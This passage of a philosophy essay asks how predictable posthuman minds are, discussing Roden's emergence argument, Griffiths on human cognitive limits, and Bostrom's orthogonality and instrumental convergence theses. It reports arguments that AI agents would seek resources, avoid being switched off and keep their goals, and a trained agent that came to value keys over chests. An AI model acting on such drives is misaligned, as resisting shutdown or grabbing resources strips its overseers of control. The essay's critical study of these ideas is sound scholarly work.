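Roden thinks people can learn what posthumans are like only as posthumans emerge. In the 2010 paper, he denied that any "posthumanology" could be worked out in advance. He later explained why with the idea of diachronic emergence, which he took from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. A property is diachronically emergent if it results from a process that takes time and nobody can infer it from the process's initial state, so the only way to find out about it is to let the process run.

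Even when a system's rules are very simple, people may have to run it to find out what it will do. In the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, each square of a grid is either live or dead. At every step, a live square stays live if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead square comes alive if exactly three are. One starting pattern has only five live squares, yet takes 1,103 steps to settle down. People discovered this by running the game, and nobody could have seen it just by looking at the five squares.

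Roden has two main reasons for expecting disconnection to be hard to predict. First, very different technologies could each cause a disconnection, so we learn almost nothing about posthumans from knowing only that they would have disconnected. Second, the only sure way to prove that a technology is feasible is to build a working prototype. He infers that people may not know which technology could cause a disconnection until one is already in prospect, and that nobody could predict the morally important features of a disconnection before it happened.

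The point about prototypes doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because we can know a good deal about what something would be like while being unsure whether it is feasible. In Roden's own example, controlled nuclear fusion, physicists who doubted that a fusion power station would ever work still knew what fuel it would use and roughly how much energy each reaction would release.

Emergence doesn't rule out partial forecasts either. In the Game of Life, a square's next state depends only on its current state and the squares that touch it, so no pattern can spread by more than one square per step. Anyone can therefore prove, without running the game, that after 100 steps every live square will lie within 100 squares of the original pattern. Similarly, Roden may be right that nobody could derive a full description of posthumans in advance, but people might still be able to predict something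 important about them.

Roden adds that emergence is an obstacle only to predicting the first disconnection of a given type, because people who had observed it could predict others from similar causes. But if disconnections can have very different causes, few may be of the same type. For example, watching self-copying robots leave the Wide Human would teach someone little about people who left it by giving up sentences.

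### Limits that apply to any mind

Some forecasts follow from physics. Light takes between about three and 22 minutes to travel from Earth to Mars, depending on where the planets are. A mind with parts on both planets would face at least that delay whenever one part consulted the other, so each part would have to be able to handle emergencies alone. Other forecasts follow from the mathematics of computation. There are more ways to order sixty errands than there are atoms in the observable universe, so any planner, whatever it is made of, needs a way to rule out most of those orders without examining them.

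These forecasts don't require a human essence, but they are general enough to apply to bees as well as posthumans. We can say more if we know how a mind came about. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, points out that an intelligent alien would presumably be a product of evolution, so it would not be very surprising if it cared about food, injury, predators and its offspring. If it belonged to a social species, it might also resent those who took more than their share.

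An artificial mind need not care about any of this. Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" is that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, meaning one pursued for its own sake. A very intelligent machine might want only to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. If Bostrom is right, an alien creature could be easier to predict than a machine built by humans.

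### Griffiths on human limits

The psychologist Thomas Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, explains many features of human thought by the limits people think under. They have little time to learn, each has one brain of fixed power, and they can't copy what is in one brain directly into another. Griffiths asks how intelligence might differ in a machine without these limits.

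A human life contains less than a million hours of experience, and early humans who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would not have survived. People therefore need strong predispositions that lead them to the right conclusion from a few cases. Engineers can often give a machine more data instead. Engineers trained the language model GPT-3 on over 400 billion tokens of text, more than a person could say in 5,000 years of talking without a break.

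A longer life also makes it worth exploring for longer. If you have just moved to a town, you have a reason to try its restaurants, but on your last night you may as well go to your favourite. By the same reasoning, a mind that expected to last ten thousand years should spend far longer than a human childhood learning about the world.

Limited computing power helps to explain why people break problems into parts. Mathematicians have used computers to show that 20 moves are always enough to solve a Rubik's cube. The fastest human solvers need around 50, but a short booklet can explain their methods, which have recognisable stages such as completing one side. The shortest solutions have little such structure. Griffiths thinks Go experts similarly found some computer play alien because the programs chose moves for a small expected advantage many steps later rather than to achieve a nearer goal.

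He describes the trade-off between thinking and acting with a formula. A thinker with limited resources should choose the computation c that gives the highest value of

maxₐ E_c[u(x)] − cost(c)

Here a is an action, x is its outcome, u(x) is how good the outcome is, and E_c is the expected value as the thinker estimates it after carrying out the computation. Suppose a correct decision is worth 100 points and a wrong one nothing, with points deducted for the effort of deciding. A rule of thumb takes no effort and is right 80 per cent of the time. A full calculation is always right, but the deduction is 30 points for a person and only 5 for a machine. The person does better with the rule, which averages 80 points against 70 for calculating, while the machine does better to calculate, scoring 95 against 80. So we can expect a well-designed machine to rely less on rules of thumb wherever thinking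 takes it little effort.

Griffiths regards language, teaching and institutions such as scientific journals as ways around the third limit. Machines that could copy what they had learned directly into one another might not need any of these. If so, language solves a problem that some minds don't have, which makes it harder to accept Brandom's view that every thinker must take part in a practice of giving and asking for reasons.

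The three limits don't amount to a human essence, since Griffiths notes that all vertebrates share them and that a machine could too. A space probe with little power and a slow connection to Earth would have to learn quickly and decide for itself, so it might come to resemble us in some ways. But the limits can't fully explain human intelligence, because mice have them too and don't have human-like intelligence.

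Predictions about what a machine will be like also have to account for the limits of whoever produced its training data, as well as the machine's own. Engineers can give language models far more text than any person could read and can copy them exactly. Yet the models use language and often work through problems in stages, largely because they learned from text written by people, who have those limits.

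### From training to goals

Bostrom thinks we might predict a machine's goals if we knew what its designers wanted and could trust their skill. A machine made by copying a person's brain might inherit that person's motives. He warns that the copying, or later changes to the copy, could easily corrupt those motives.

Skilled designers can also give an agent a goal they did not intend. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. The agent came to value the keys themselves, and when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Its behaviour in training had been consistent with both goals, just as a girl's sums with small numbers are consistent with both plus and quus.

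Thorstad expects such mistakes to become less likely as systems learn from a wider range of situations. He asked the chatbot GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked if it would give every living human tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Wider training should help, because more situations rule out more of the wrong goals. But a chatbot's answer is weak evidence of how it would act, and a posthuman might meet situations unlike any in its training.

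### Means that serve almost any goal

An observer may be able to predict some of an agent's behaviour without knowing its final goals. Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would have certain "basic drives" unless somebody counteracted them. Bostrom developed the idea into the "instrumental convergence thesis". He argued that some means are useful for almost any goal, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He lists survival, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. For instance, a machine whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi could calculate more with more computers, and none if someone dismantled it.

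Bostrom allows for many exceptions to the thesis. Software that can copy itself need not preserve every copy. Intelligence has drawbacks, and not every creature benefits from keeping it. A young sea squirt, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its brain. Even where the thesis holds, Bostrom thinks we could predict only the general means an agent would seek, because a very intelligent agent might get them in ways we would never think of.

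Thorstad objects that an agent might not pursue something even if it would be useful. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Anyone arguing that artificial agents are likely to disempower humanity would have to show that the agents would want power enough to accept that result.

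Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to give the thesis a mathematical basis in 2021. They considered every way of swapping an agent's rewards among the possible states of its world, and showed that at least as many of these arrangements favour moving to where the agent can reach more states as favour moving to where it can reach fewer. A switched-off agent can reach only one state, so they inferred that most agents would tend to avoid being switched off.

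Thorstad replies by imagining Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can enter but never leave, where it does something harmless like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, Turner's reasoning implies that most agents would tend to go there. If, as someone might object, a sophisticated agent would see that all these states are much the same, then we can't predict what agents will do by counting states. Thorstad's reply is effective because a forecast depends on which goals engineers are likely to produce, and the theorem doesn't establish how likely any of them is.

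Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic. He proves that power, on several natural definitions, is useful for most goals, but also that no such definition can rank every pair of options. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and an agent must choose between two powers. It can rule out any one outcome, which leaves each of the others with a chance of 1/9. Or it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/4, which leaves each of the others with a chance of 1/12. An agent that dreads one outcome and is equally happy with the rest will choose the first power, while an agent that wants only one outcome will choose the second, because it prefers a chance of 1/4 to 1/9. If we don't know how an agent came by its goals, we can't tell which power it is more likely to choose.

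Tarsney thinks convergence is a better guide to agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, because the ability to bring about almost any outcome would serve almost any goal. It is a poorer guide if future agents live among many others of similar strength, because seeking power would then be risky and they might have to give up other things they wanted.

Some items on Bostrom's list are less secure than others. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) argues that a rational agent need not try to keep its goals. A student who no longer wants to be a doctor can rationally skip the medical entrance exam, because the exam would not serve any goal she still has. Many agents might still keep their goals, however, because keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it. Sharadin (2024) argues more generally that the alarming conclusions do not follow on either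 of two accounts of what it means to promote a goal.

Despite these criticisms, we can still predict that a posthuman with long-term goals would probably need energy and materials, and might compete with humans for them. Roden was therefore wrong to suggest that nothing morally important about posthumans could be predictable. But this prediction assumes that the posthuman has lasting goals, which a hyperplastic agent might not have. Even if we were right that a posthuman would want energy, we might have no idea what it would use the energy for.

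### The posthuman impasse

A forecast of what posthumans would need is not enough to judge whether people should create them. Trying to make that judgment leads to the posthuman impasse, which Roden described in 2010 as an obligation to "evaluate the unevaluable". People could try to avoid the impasse by considering only how new technology would affect humans and their slightly enhanced relatives, but that is hard to defend when posthumans might be wonderful or might cause human extinction.

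In the novel *Accelerando*, the software economy pulverises inhabited planets and puts the material to more productive use. The novelist can simply decide that this is dreadful, but Roden argues that people faced with real posthumans couldn't assume that a world without humans would be worse than a world without posthumans.

He may be right about that comparison, but people often don't need it. The inhabitants of a planet have a serious complaint against anyone who pulverises it, whatever replaces them, and a forecast about competition for resources can warn them of the danger. The impasse is harder to escape in judging whether posthumans' lives would be good for the posthumans themselves, because such forecasts give little help there, especially if the posthumans had experiences but no self.

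### Creating posthumans to find out

Roden tries to escape the impasse by appealing to diachronic emergence. He argues that if people have an interest in evaluating posthumans, and can do so only once some exist, they have an interest in making or becoming posthumans, at least where this would make posthumans easier to understand.

The precautionary principle seems to forbid creating posthumans in order to evaluate them. All of its many versions place a heavier burden of proof on those who defend a potentially disastrous activity than on those who oppose it. If disconnections are emergent, nobody can show in advance that one would be safe.

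Roden answers that the strictest version of the principle defeats itself. If it forbade every choice with uncertain long-term effects, it would forbid giving up a technology as well as developing one, since people depend on their technical systems and might suffer terribly without them. A more sensible version would require reasonable evidence of harm before anyone took precautions, but Roden thinks no such evidence would exist until a disconnection was close. He cites the nineteenth-century logicians George Boole and Gottlob Frege as a comparison. Their work underlies modern programming languages, but no forecaster of their time could have foreseen its effects. He concludes that people have to put themselves in a position to recognise dangerous technologies, and that trying to create posthumans is compatible with reasonable precaution.

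People could have more evidence than this reply implies. Roden defines disconnection by independence, so a machine that could almost power, repair and copy itself without help would deserve attention whatever it was thinking. Engineers could notice this well before the machine was fully independent, and they could then stop. The need to recognise dangerous technologies is a reason to study them up to that point, but not to go beyond it.

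Creating posthumans might be irreversible. In 1935, scientists released cane toads in Queensland to eat beetles that were damaging sugar cane. Australians have since learned a great deal about how the toads behave, but have never managed to get rid of them. Posthumans could be even harder to remove, since they would by definition be able to act outside the human system. Whatever people learned from the first disconnection from that system would also come too late to help them decide whether to allow it.

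Wanting to know what something would be like is not always a good enough reason to create it. A couple who both carry the gene for a serious disease may badly want to know what their child's life would be like, but they shouldn't have a child to find out. If they decide against having one, they no longer need to know. Similarly, people need to evaluate posthumans mainly because they might create some. Roden could reply that they might do so unintentionally, as Boole and Frege did when they helped bring about the computer. That is a reason to watch where present research is leading, but it doesn't justify trying to create posthumans.

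Volunteers who became posthuman would at least have chosen the risk, but their reports might be hard to trust. Bostrom observes that people who don't particularly like children sometimes decide to have one, expecting to love it when it arrives. A volunteer who was delighted with her new life might have discovered that it was good, or the alteration might have changed what delighted her. Her friends could ask whether she remembered her earlier doubts and how she would answer them now. If she could no longer explain her answers in terms they understood, they would know she was pleased but not whether they had reason to make the same choice.
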